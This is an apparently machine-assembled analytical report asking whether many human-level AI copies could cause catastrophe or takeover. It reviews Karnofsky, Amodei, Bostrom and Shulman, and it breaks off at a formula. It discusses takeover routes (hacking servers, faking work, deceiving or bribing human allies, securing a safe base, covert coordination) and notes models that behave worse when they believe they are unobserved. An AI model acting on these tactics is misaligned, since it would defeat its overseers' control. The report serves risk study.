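# Whether AI no smarter than the best humans could suffice for catastrophe

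## The question and the terms it needs

Some researchers and philosophers worry that artificial intelligence could kill most or all of humanity, or leave people alive but unable to decide their own future. In most versions of this worry, the AI is far smarter than any person. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a tally of arguments by speakers on AI risk, lists 14 chains of reasoning, from 12 speakers, in which AI systems become "vastly more capable", follow their own aims and displace humanity. Six more chains, from four speakers, rest on the gap in intelligence alone, on the grounds that people cannot control or bargain with something so much smarter than they are.

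But anyone can copy software, and the copies can work fast and without rest. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that a large enough workforce of AIs, each no better than a very good human expert, might be dangerous too. Whether he is right depends on exactly what "no better" rules out.

### The argument in five steps

The usual argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers build AI systems that are highly capable and can act on plans.
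2. Some of these systems are misaligned, meaning that they have aims that conflict with what their developers and users want.
3. A misaligned system tries to gain power, because power helps with almost any aim.
4. It succeeds.
5. The loss is lasting.

The best-known long version of the argument comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets it out as six premises. One of them, that companies and states will have strong incentives to build such systems, is not listed as a separate step above. Step 4 corresponds to the premise that the problem will "scale to the full disempowerment of humanity". Disempowerment here means that humanity loses the ability to decide its own future, whether or not people die.

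Steps 2 and 3 are open to serious objections. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of a person's goals, but points out that most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. An AI might likewise find power useful but not want it if getting it meant ruining humanity. Rose Hadshar's 2023 review, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concluded that it is hard to be very sure either that power-seeking by misaligned AI is a large threat to humanity's future or that it is no such threat. This report sets these doubts aside, assumes that a misaligned system exists and wants control, and focuses on step 4.

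That step gets little argument because authors often assume it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) stipulates an AI that can dominate humanity. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) relies on a comparison with chess, where nobody can foresee the moves by which a superhuman program will win, but everybody knows that it will. The comparison works only if the AI outmatches humanity as the program outmatches a human player. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the misalignment scenario typically assumes either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs well across a wide range of tasks much as people do, or superintelligence, which surpasses human thinking. The chess comparison gives no reason to think that humanity must lose to AGI in this sense.

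### Models, copies and agents

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the outputs come close to what the developers reward. After training, the weights are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

An instance, or copy, is one running process of the model. Each instance has its own context, which is the text and data it is working with at that moment, and a thousand instances can work on a thousand different tasks. Because they all run from the same weights, they share skills, dispositions and flaws. If one copy has the skill to break into a certain kind of server, they all do, and a trick that works on one will probably work on the others in the same situation.

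An agent is an instance that uses tools to take actions over many steps to pursue a goal. Ordinary software around the model supplies the tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an action, the software executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next action. The same model can therefore answer single questions in one deployment and run as an agent in another. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats autonomy as a property of the whole deployment and not of the model.

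Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it. It limits how many instances of the model can run at once and how fast they run. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, and the same chips can run the model once training is over. So a developer who has just trained a human-level model already has the hardware to run many instances of it at once.

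### The human-level cap

The human-level cap is the assumption that no single copy of an AI does better at any task than the best human experts would with the same time and information. The cap applies to each task separately, so even a copy that is mediocre at most tasks cannot outperform the best experts at another.

"The same time" needs care, since a fast copy gets through more work in an hour than a person does. The fair comparison is in working time. Let H(T, h) be the quality of the best result that human experts reach on task T in h hours, and A(T, h) the quality that one copy reaches after the equivalent of h human working hours. The cap says that

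A(T, h) ≤ H(T, h) for every task T and every h.

If the copy runs s times as fast as a person, it does s × h hours of work in h hours of clock time, so its ceiling is H(T, s × h). The fast copy can beat any expert working to the same deadline if extra time helps experts with the task, but it only reaches the same answer sooner if experts get no further in a year than in a week. Converting clock time to working time would be natural for a simulated human brain. It is partly a convention for a language model, because the model's work does not divide into human hours in any obvious way.

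Breadth raises a similar difficulty. A copy that matched the best virologist at virology and the best programmer at programming would outdo any one person at a job that needed both skills, without outdoing either expert in their own field. For such a job, it is most sensible to compare the copy with the two experts working together. Having both kinds of knowledge in one system then counts as an advantage of software and does not break the cap.

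The inequality does not limit what a group can do. No single engineer can design every part of a smartphone, but companies whose engineers all satisfy the cap do it routinely, an example from AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the same point about AI in reply to the suggestion that a model trained to imitate people might stay at the human level. It argues that such a model imitates nearly everyone who ever wrote anything, not one person, and that it can use tools, search quickly and exchange information among millions of instances far faster than people can by speaking. It says imitation alone may be enough to take such a system past human capabilities. That is plausible for work that is easy to divide but much less obvious for other work, and the paper does not measure how much of the work of a takeover could be divided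 this way.

The cap is assumed in order to find out which parts of the argument need better-than-human thinking. It is not a forecast, since AI models in 2026 already exceed people in some fields, and specialised systems passed the best human chess players long ago. A looser version allows a few narrow superhuman skills but holds everything else at the human level. Such a set of abilities, far above people in some skills and below them in others, is called a jagged profile.

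The looser version is close to what Carlsmith originally meant. The dangerous systems in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) need to outperform the best humans only on "some set of tasks" that give significant power to whoever does them at an advanced level. They must also be able to plan and to understand what gaining power would involve.

### Three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished three ways in which a mind could be far beyond ours.

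A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example, which Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is an emulation of a human brain (a working simulation in a computer) that runs at ten thousand times the speed of the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The thesis example is plausible because four hours at that speed amount to 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without sleep.

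A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing organisation in most fields. This definition excludes every existing group, so there is no real example. The smartphone company also consists of many minds working together, but on much too small a scale. It would need vastly more staff or much better organisation, and the same superiority in science, politics and war as well.

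A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better, so it can do things that people in practice cannot. AISafety.info illustrates the difference with general relativity, which Einstein invented but ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have. Bostrom compares it to the gap between humans and other animals, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter.

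Speed and numbers are also not interchangeable. The same summary gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching at once would be only a little faster than one. The faster person has an advantage in serial speed, meaning how fast one mind gets through a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.

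The human-level cap rules out quality superintelligence in any single copy but allows speed and collective superintelligence. Bostrom held that each form could eventually build the others, so a large group of fast, human-level AIs might design a qualitatively smarter mind, and the cap would no longer hold. That may well happen, but it would be the usual argument about smarter-than-human AI with an extra stage at the start. Keeping the cap in place means asking what the group could do without the help of a smarter mind.

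### Is a crowd of copies already a superintelligence?

Some people would object to the question because they would call enough fast copies of such an AI a superintelligence. The clearest case for this usage is in *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An employee of the European AI Office wrote the reply in a personal capacity. MIRI reserves "superintelligence" for an AI that is well ahead of people in every kind of ability, including economic, scientific and military ability. The reply describes billions of AIs running at a hundred times human speed, each about as clever as some smart friends and good at working in large teams. Such a collective would probably soon surpass humanity in the capacities MIRI lists, and so meet the definition. The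 reply calls it an annoying quibble to object that the collective is many minds and not one.

The author is trying to show that a superintelligence of this kind need not kill everyone. This makes the concession on step 4 more interesting, because the author expects the collective to behave well and still assumes that it could win. The post bases this assumption on an intuition about what billions of fast, clever workers could do, not on any estimate of the hardware or of how well they would cooperate.

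Bostrom's older definition seems to point the other way. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) required an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and expressly excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Yet the same definition allows an ensemble of networked computers, and a hundredfold speed-up would remove much of the conversational difficulty, since the copies could confer and agree on an answer while the questioner waited. Together, the copies would still have to be much smarter than the best humans in practically every field, and it is doubtful that they could be in fields where the work cannot be divided among them.

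In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) deliberately start from the concept of "prepotent" AI rather than superintelligence. An AI technology is prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of humans could stop or reverse the change even by unanimous agreement. The definition does not depend on how intelligent the technology is. They compare it to a virus, which can destroy a large animal by getting past its immune system and copying itself, without being more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense.

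If the collective counts as a superintelligence, the question is whether people could assemble one from parts no smarter than themselves. If it doesn't, the question is whether something short of superintelligence could take over. Both questions depend on how many copies there are, how fast they run, how well they work together and what the defenders have, and the practical worry is the same. In the author's story, nothing dangerous happens when the developers train the model. The danger arises when they go from running one copy at human speed to running billions at a hundred times that speed, and tests on a single copy could miss it.

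### Three outcomes

"Catastrophe" covers at least three outcomes that call for different abilities.

Mass deaths are the easiest catastrophe for an attacker to cause, because it has to succeed only once and doesn't need to keep control of anything afterwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an AI that secretly prepares a contagious and lethal virus and releases it. Societies would then need months or years to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine. The paper assumes a superintelligent attacker, but the delay comes mainly from clinical trials and manufacturing, which would take just as long if the attacker were only as good as the best human biologists. That limit on ability might affect whether the attacker could prepare and release the virus at all.

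Disempowerment requires more in one respect, because the AI has to gain control and keep it while people try to take it back. But it need not involve any deaths, and it may not even require an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence step by step as machines replace them in the economy, the state and culture, without any coordinated attempt by AIs to seize power. That route skips step 3 of the argument and removes most of the need for strategic ability (skill at planning against opponents who adapt, including choosing when to act and what to conceal).

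Extinction is a separate problem. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people live scattered across the globe and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, so a process that could wreck the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to reach every survivor. An AI that still needed human workers for electricity and hardware would also cut off its own supplies by killing everyone. Critch and Krueger describe a slower route, in which an AI that controlled the planet and did not care about people could make it uninhabitable as a side effect, because humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air and clean water, and machines do not. The AI would have to gain control first, but would then need little extra skill to cause extinction this way.

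Sienicki and Sienicki put the bookkeeping in a formula. Write C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, E for any of the permanent outcomes they count (extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment), and Q for the probability that humanity avoids all of these given that C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

As an illustration, if the chance of catastrophe were 10% and the chance of coming through one were 95%, the first term would be 0.5%. Gradual disempowerment belongs in the second term. Evidence that human-level copies could cause a terrible disaster raises P(C) but may leave Q unchanged. Sienicki and Sienicki accordingly reject the claim that serious systemic risk requires superintelligence, but they do not conclude that moderately capable systems could bring about a permanent outcome. They would first want a credible pathway to such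 an outcome, including an account of why the survivors could not recover.

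## The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) offers a pathway of this kind for AIs that are no smarter than people. "Defeat" here means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so lost jobs and misinformation don't count. The argument has five premises:

1. AIs have roughly human skills.
2. Their population comes to rival humanity's.
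3. They earn money and do research, which pays for more copies.
4. They coordinate with each other against humanity.
5. They secure a base where people cannot switch them off.

Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Each copy might be about as able as a well-paid scientist, software engineer or trader, which would not make it smarter than the best humans.

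Karnofsky estimates, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, but only 5–10% of the world's working-age population, so the copies would have to multiply to rival humanity.

Karnofsky argues that the AIs could increase their numbers by earning money to rent more hardware and by finding ways to run more copies on each chip. Billions of copies might follow quickly, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. He admits that the speed is hard to judge, and he gives no growth rate. At first, the AIs would also have to get every extra chip from a human seller.

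Karnofsky assumes coordination outright. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AIs that join forces to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reason for other essays. A footnote suggests that the AIs could open email accounts and write to each other, but knowing whom to trust would be harder. An AI that proposes a revolt to a stranger has to know that the stranger is not a loyal AI, or a security officer posing as a rebel, and overseers might be reading the mailbox anyway. The assumption is legitimate because the essay claims only that AIs could win if they coordinated, but only this assumption makes the several hundred million AI employees an enemy.

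Karnofsky gives examples of how the AIs could get a safe base, which they would need because people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. Human allies, whom the AIs might bribe, deceive or threaten, could rent servers and buy property in their own names. Copies of the AIs could also exploit security holes in their owner's servers and fake useful work. A base that grew strong enough might then deter attack, as many small countries do. Karnofsky calls these examples speculative. They show that a base is possible, but not that AIs in revolt would probably get one.

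The essay also gives a second version of the argument, in which cautious people allow human-level AI only a tiny share of the world's computing power. Karnofsky, borrowing a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, calls the rest of the hardware "dry tinder". A single AI that broke into enough servers could make a few copies of itself, recruit some people, earn money and rent more servers. This version requires less cooperation among strangers, since every rebel is a copy of the same AI, but the AI needs more skill at hacking and concealment at the start, when it has no copies to help it.

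### People on another planet

Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks most people would find that alarming, and so should find a large population of AIs without bodies alarming too.

These people have several limits that the AIs share. The most obvious is that they cannot do physical work on Earth, such as repairing a generator or guarding a building. For any such task they have to pay, persuade or trick someone, or take over a machine that is already in place. They know only what somebody has put online or what a connected sensor reports. They also depend on a link that people on Earth could cut.

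The attackers in the comparison, however, have their own planet, and the AIs do not. Nobody on Earth can reach that planet, and the attackers feed themselves and raise their children without our help. The AIs run on computers in buildings that people own, supply with electricity and can walk into. The attackers therefore start with a safe base, while Karnofsky has to argue separately that the AIs could get one. The comparison also treats the attackers as united, although several hundred million real people would quarrel, and some of them would probably warn us.

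In another way, the comparison makes defence look too easy. No company would hire hostile strangers from another planet to write its software, but companies will give AIs passwords and put them to work. Earth could cut its link to the planet with little disruption, whereas shutting down the AIs could halt much of the economy. So the comparison is a good reason to think that an enemy without a body could be dangerous, but it doesn't reliably predict who would win.

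### A country of geniuses

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Millions of copies of one model run on the hardware that trained it, at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can work separately or team up as people do. The essay is mainly about benefits, such as cures for diseases.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million such geniuses appeared around 2027. He answers that, if they chose to, they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", by force or by influence. He supposes that each takes ten mental actions for every one a human takes. If the work divides well, they would be equivalent to 500 million people at normal speed, which is in the same range as Karnofsky's several hundred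 million.

Amodei's geniuses exceed the cap, although their numbers and speed are compatible with it. Each is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and outperforms the most capable humans at anything a person can do through a computer. The 2026 essay adds that each is far more capable than any statesman, which implies superhuman strategic ability. Amodei's conclusion relies on this superiority. He recalls that people feared conquest by Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and reasons that a "much smarter and more capable" country could also be a threat. Under the cap, the geniuses would be no smarter than top human experts, and they would have no army or land. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had both and still did not take over the world.

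Amodei's answer to the objection that AIs lack bodies still holds if they are no smarter than the best humans. He notes that the AIs could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, speed up research on new robots, or pay people. None of these obviously requires a genius, and plenty of people already act on behalf of someone they have never met.

The 2024 essay also describes what intelligence cannot do alone. Amodei points out that extra pilots don't help an air force much once it runs out of planes. The limits he lists include the slowness of experiments and construction, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and physics. He is writing about progress in fields like medicine, but a takeover would meet most of the same limits. For example, an AI could build a robot army only as fast as factories could produce the robots. A hostile AI would escape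 some of the limits, because it would not have to obey the law or avoid hurting people. Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways around many of them in time, which would favour an attacker that could wait.

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the country of geniuses would probably arrive if the steady gains from more computing power and training lasted another year or two. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wanted developers to improve AI models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. If he is right about the timing, AI may remain no smarter than the best humans for only a short time.

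### Rivals, warnings and the off switch

Many companies and governments will have AI, so perhaps some AIs would keep others in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if AIs in general have different goals from humans and will coordinate against them, because all AIs would then be opposing all humans. This reply again depends on the premise that AIs will coordinate. If some AIs stay loyal to their users, they should be counted with the humans, whose side may well be larger.

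Amodei has a better reply. Developers use similar training methods, so the methods could fail everywhere in the same way, and most systems may even derive from a few base models. He adds that where attack is easier than defence, a small minority of misaligned AIs could do great damage even if the rest are loyal. Both points have force, but AIs with the same flaw need not be allies, since two AIs that each want power for themselves are rivals. And easy attack would help AIs cause mass deaths more than it would help them disempower humanity, because disempowerment requires keeping control.

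People might also see trouble coming. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents, such as AIs caught stealing or lying, but doubts that they would make the world stop using AI. He thinks most of the rebels would behave well until they had a real chance, much as people in a civil war go from peace to fighting quickly once they think others will join them. He seems right about the speed, but governments catch many plots early, and a plot with millions of members would give them many chances to do so.

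Testing is a weaker safeguard when models can tell that they are being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that some of Anthropic's safety tests were tests. When researchers altered a test model's internals to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. Recognising a test takes no superhuman ability, so this problem would remain even if AI were no smarter than the best humans. Developers can still monitor what the copies do after release, especially how they use money and servers.

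Karnofsky concedes that people's ability to switch AIs off would make a takeover harder, but replies that AIs in the safe base could keep running. He adds that once AIs elsewhere began helping the base, people who shut them down would lose the use of their own servers and robots without stopping the base. This is plausible if the base already exists. Before that, the AIs would have to gather money and hardware secretly, and having more of them would help with the work but make discovery more likely.

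### Managers, factories and governments

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* is a 2022 reply to Karnofsky by a self-described non-specialist. Its date comes from Karnofsky's assumption that human-level AI arrives around 2036. It expresses doubt that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to good use within a year or so. For example, the manager of a commodity trading firm who suddenly received a million staff would have to write job descriptions and build a hierarchy. A million drones watching a city might be easier to manage than a thousand office workers, who have to do things in the right order and keep out of each other's way.

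The reply itself lists several ways around this: research may divide into separate projects, some AIs could manage others, and companies would have years to prepare. But at least until fighting starts, a revolt would also consist of office work. The rebels would need their own hierarchy and would have to hide it from the managers of the official one.

The reply also questions how fast the AIs could get rich. Ideas earn little until someone turns them into products, and physical products need prototypes, suppliers, regulatory approval and customers. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* puts the delay at about 10 to 15 years for medicines, compared with weeks or months for a phone app, and predicts that the first developer would be alone in the market for only six months to two years. Investors who saw human-level AI coming might also have already driven up the price of energy, land and raw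 materials. The developer could borrow against its inventions, so growth need not stall, but these obstacles are good reasons to doubt that the AI population would explode within months, except perhaps through software and finance.

One objection concerns governments. At 2021 prices, the training run that Karnofsky assumes would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of world output. The reply expects states to pay much of the cost even if the price falls a long way. The United States and China would each fear the other's lead, and would probably want weapons, mines and surveillance from their AIs before science. They might also keep the AIs in hardened sites with their own power supply and protection against missiles. Such a site would be very nearly the safe base Karnofsky describes, except that people would build it, to keep out spies and rival states.

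So the criticism supports one of the shakier premises. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* still finds an AI takeover plausible, but does not treat such large numbers of copies as critical to it. If so, a few thousand trusted copies in a military network could be more dangerous than a hundred million that do accounts. Running in the network would not by itself give them control of the site, though, because the people who work there could still turn them off.

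### Why has no human taken over the world?

Many people have wanted to rule the world and none has succeeded, so human-level ability is evidently not enough by itself. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* discusses the possible reasons they failed and which of those reasons would also stop a human-level AI.

Most people don't want to rule the world, because they value other people's freedom, prefer a quiet life, or find constant ambition exhausting. An AI may not tire in this way, and a misaligned one may not care about anyone's freedom. The risk of failure could still deter it. The post gives the example of an AI that wants paperclips and expects its engineers to shut it down at the end of the year. If a takeover would probably fail, the AI may do best by running its factory until then and making 100,000 paperclips.

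A conqueror can die in an accident, and for most of history armies and messages moved too slowly for anyone to conquer the world in one lifetime. An AI that exists as only one copy is even more fragile than a person, because deleting files is easier than killing someone. Once it has copies in places that nobody knows about, fragility mostly stops being an obstacle.

When an opportunity appears, many people compete for it, and the winner has to share the gains with helpers. If someone becomes too powerful, others combine against them or tax them. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* argues that much the same would apply to a human-level AI. It could start an online business, but so could everyone else, including other AIs of similar ability. This competition is a problem for Karnofsky's account of growth, in which a huge population of AIs earns high incomes, partly by trading. Several hundred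 million AIs could not all beat the market the way a few excellent traders can, because somebody has to be on the losing side.

People of roughly equal power can agree, openly or tacitly, that nobody will try to take everything. An AI would find such a deal hard to propose, because the offer would reveal that it had considered a takeover and give people a reason to switch it off. Neither side could easily check that the other meant to keep its word. Mutual restraint is a weaker obstacle to takeover for AIs than for people, because AIs may have less to gain from being open about what they want.

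**Dependence on other people.** Commenters on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* point out that a ruler's power consists almost entirely of other people's obedience. Soldiers can steal, desert or stage a coup, and institutions that prevent this take generations to build. No office of world ruler exists for anyone to seize, either. An AI whose copies were completely loyal to one another could do without many of these institutions. This difference would help an AI more than any of the others, but the advantage depends on the coordination that Karnofsky assumes.

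Rulers also need luck. One commenter imagines a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping the attempt. The chance of getting past all of them is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99 to the power of 1,000). The commenter suggests that if a thousand AIs tried, one might succeed. On these figures, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 4%, rising to about 99% with 100,000 attempts. This is the strongest argument from numbers, but it works only if the attempts are independent. Copies of one model would tend to fail at the same obstacle, and after catching the first few hundred, people would be looking for the rest.

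## What software minds have that people lack

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes that the AIs would coordinate, but other authors have tried to explain why they would. Copies of one program run on the same weights, so they should have the same goals and little reason to conflict. No human army or company has had this advantage, which is one of several that come from being software.

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints ten advantages from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Five come from hardware: faster components, faster signals between them, more of them, more memory, and greater reliability and lifespan. The other five come from software: it is easy to edit, it is easy to duplicate, copies can share goals, they can share memories, and designers can add new modules and algorithms.

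Some of these advantages would put an AI above the human-level cap. A mind with a far larger working memory, or with a module built for business strategy, would probably outthink the best human experts. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) adds freedom from human biases, which might have the same effect. An AI within the cap could still have the advantages of copying, sharing what one copy learns, working without rest, restarting from a saved state, communicating quickly and having identical dispositions. It could also have greater serial speed, depending on the hardware.

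### Copying an expert

Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, according to figures Sotala cites, and people typically need two or three decades before they can do productive work. A new copy of an AI needs only a computer to run on. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) writes that a company could also copy a small team that had worked well together and set the copies to work on a thousand projects at once. Patel gives only a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes how fully automated firms will work.

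In a takeover, copying matters most where a skill is scarce. Human plotters might spend years looking for one person who is both expert enough and willing to help, whereas an AI with the skill can run as many copies of itself as its hardware allows.

Getting the hardware is the obvious difficulty. Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run about 12,000 copies of itself if it hijacked as many home computers as the most successful criminals of the time had. He assumed that home computers were a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012 and that each copy needed 10¹³ operations per second. He did not account for memory, and today's leading models need far more memory than a home computer has.

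Copying also fails to reproduce anything an expert has besides skill. A copy of an AI that advises a general would give equally good advice, but soldiers obey the general because of rank, which can't be copied.

### Sharing what one copy learns

Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a software mind that synchronise their databases every hour, so that each knows whatever any of them has learned. This requires a common format for memories. Bostrom thinks the first emulations of human brains would lack one, but copies of a single AI model would have one from the start.

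Copies of a language model could share what they learn by writing notes for each other, or someone could train the model on their experience and give every copy the new weights. Notes are easy to send but take time to read. If a million copies each wrote one page an hour, a copy that read ten pages a second would need about 28 hours to read one hour's output. The copies would therefore have to summarise, and summaries leave things out, as they do in any large company. Patel hopes to avoid much of this loss by having AIs exchange their internal states directly, but concedes in a footnote that having to put a thought into words may usefully compress it.

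New weights would change every copy without any of them having to read anything. But rebels would need access to the developer's training system, and a bad update would damage every copy at once. The developer could also update the weights to remove a dangerous disposition from every copy, if anyone noticed it in time.

### Tireless work and restarts

An office worker works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a copy of an AI that ran at human speed without stopping would do the work of about four people. It would also work as well at the end of the week as at the beginning, provided its context had not filled up with old material. This advantage is modest, since it adds no more than having four times as many copies would.

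The ability to restart a mind from a saved state matters more. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggests saving an emulated worker's state at its most productive moment, starting a copy from that state for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. Shulman expects this to multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. The worker's owner could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest.

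Backups would also change which losses a side could accept in war. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its enemy in a first strike but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. That would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but AI copies that did not mind deletion could accept it, because the survivors could replace the lost copies as soon as they had built new hardware. Such an enemy would be harder to deter, but only if it could still make chips after the war.

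Developers also have the saved states, so they can put the same copy through thousands of staged situations to find out when it misbehaves, which nobody can do with a human suspect. This safeguard is weaker when models recognise tests, but people still benefit at least somewhat from AIs being easy to restart.

### From shared weights to shared aims

None of these advantages explains why the copies would be on the same side. The usual explanation goes roughly as follows:

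1. All the copies run on the same weights.
2. The weights determine what an AI wants, so all the copies want the same thing.
3. Workers who want the same thing have no reason to shirk, steal, inform on each other or hold out for a better deal.
4. The copies can therefore cooperate on a scale that no human group can match.

The third step describes a problem that does hold human groups back. Sotala draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who showed in 1965 that large groups of self-interested people struggle to get even what they all want. If everyone will benefit from a revolution, each person does best to stay at home and let others take the risks. Copies without any self-interest would not be tempted to do this. Patel likewise expects a firm staffed by copies to have no conflict between the workers' interests and the firm's.

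The second step is weaker. In his list, Bostrom says a "copy clan" would avoid the usual problems of coordination, but he defines a copy clan as a group of identical or nearly identical programs "sharing a common goal". Because the shared goal is part of the definition, the definition gives no reason to expect that copies would have one. Sotala is also careful, and says only that minds "might be constructed to lack any self-interest".

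Shulman describes how competition could favor superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Because its members accept deletion, a superorganism can use every method that depends on deleting copies, whereas self-concerned emulations would try to escape. In a competitive market, cheap copying drives wages down to the cost of running a copy. A superorganism with even a modest productivity advantage can then outbid self-concerned emulations, which can no longer afford the hardware they need to exist.

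Some software minds might accept deletion. Shulman points out that people disagree about what counts as survival, and someone who cares about psychological similarity might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's backup as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Shulman's paper is about emulated people, but the Oxford Martin School's announcement of a talk by him, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), extends the argument to intelligent software in general.

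In this account, unity comes from selecting copies that accept deletion, not from copying alone. Whoever does the selecting has some say over the aims the copies serve. AI companies have good commercial reasons to select models that do as customers ask and don't object when a session ends. If they succeed, they could produce a superorganism loyal to people. Shulman thinks superorganisms might even help enforce treaties, with joint teams of copies from each side inspecting both countries. The danger is that selection could produce copies that behave well at work but all share some other underlying aim.

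### The same weights with different aims

Suppose that training leaves an AI with the aim "my task should get a high score". Every copy has the same aim, but "my" refers to a different task in each, so two copies that need the same chips are rivals. Copies with an aim that doesn't contain "my", such as "this disease should disappear", would be natural allies.

Training might well give an AI an aim that refers to itself. Developers often score each attempt at a task separately, so an AI that came to care about its own score would have little reason to care about another copy's. But developers can also reward a group for a joint result, and an AI might learn an aim that has nothing to do with scores.

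Even rival copies can cooperate. They can trade favours, or a copy may reason that another copy in the same position will probably make the same choice, so if it betrays the other, it will probably be betrayed too. Shulman adds that an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would still want them to care about one another, and would train them to do so. This only works if the emulation controls the training of its successors. Copies in a company's data centre normally lack that control and would have to seize it first.

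Copies with the same weights also have different contexts. A company can use one model to write its accounts and to audit them, or to argue both sides of a negotiation. The copies will often work against each other because they are instructed to. They could still share a hidden aim that overrides their instructions, but each copy would then have to work out when to act on it, and that the others had reached the same conclusion from different information.

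Experience may also change what copies want. Shulman proposes testing the copies thoroughly and deleting each one before its values drift. This works better for an owner or a government than for a conspiracy. A conspiracy that restarted its members every few hours would keep them loyal but erase what they knew about the plot. They would need written notes to continue, which overseers could find.

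Shared weights make recruiting AI copies into a plot closer to all or nothing than recruiting people. If a thousand people were invited to join a coup, a few would probably accept and a few would call the police. A thousand copies of one model that received the same invitation in the same context would mostly give the same answer, so the plot would have either almost no informers or almost no members.

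### Shared blind spots

Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. Researchers have mostly measured this by comparing different models, which should be less alike than copies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice tests, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

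Newer studies also find that different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of the answers may have been in the training data, which could distort these correlations. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 for three AI agents that settled bets on prediction markets.

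Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested actual copies. They gave teams of up to 30 copies of the same model questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and repeated this for 13 models. Whether one copy was right correlated with whether another was right at 0.78 on average. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

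N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

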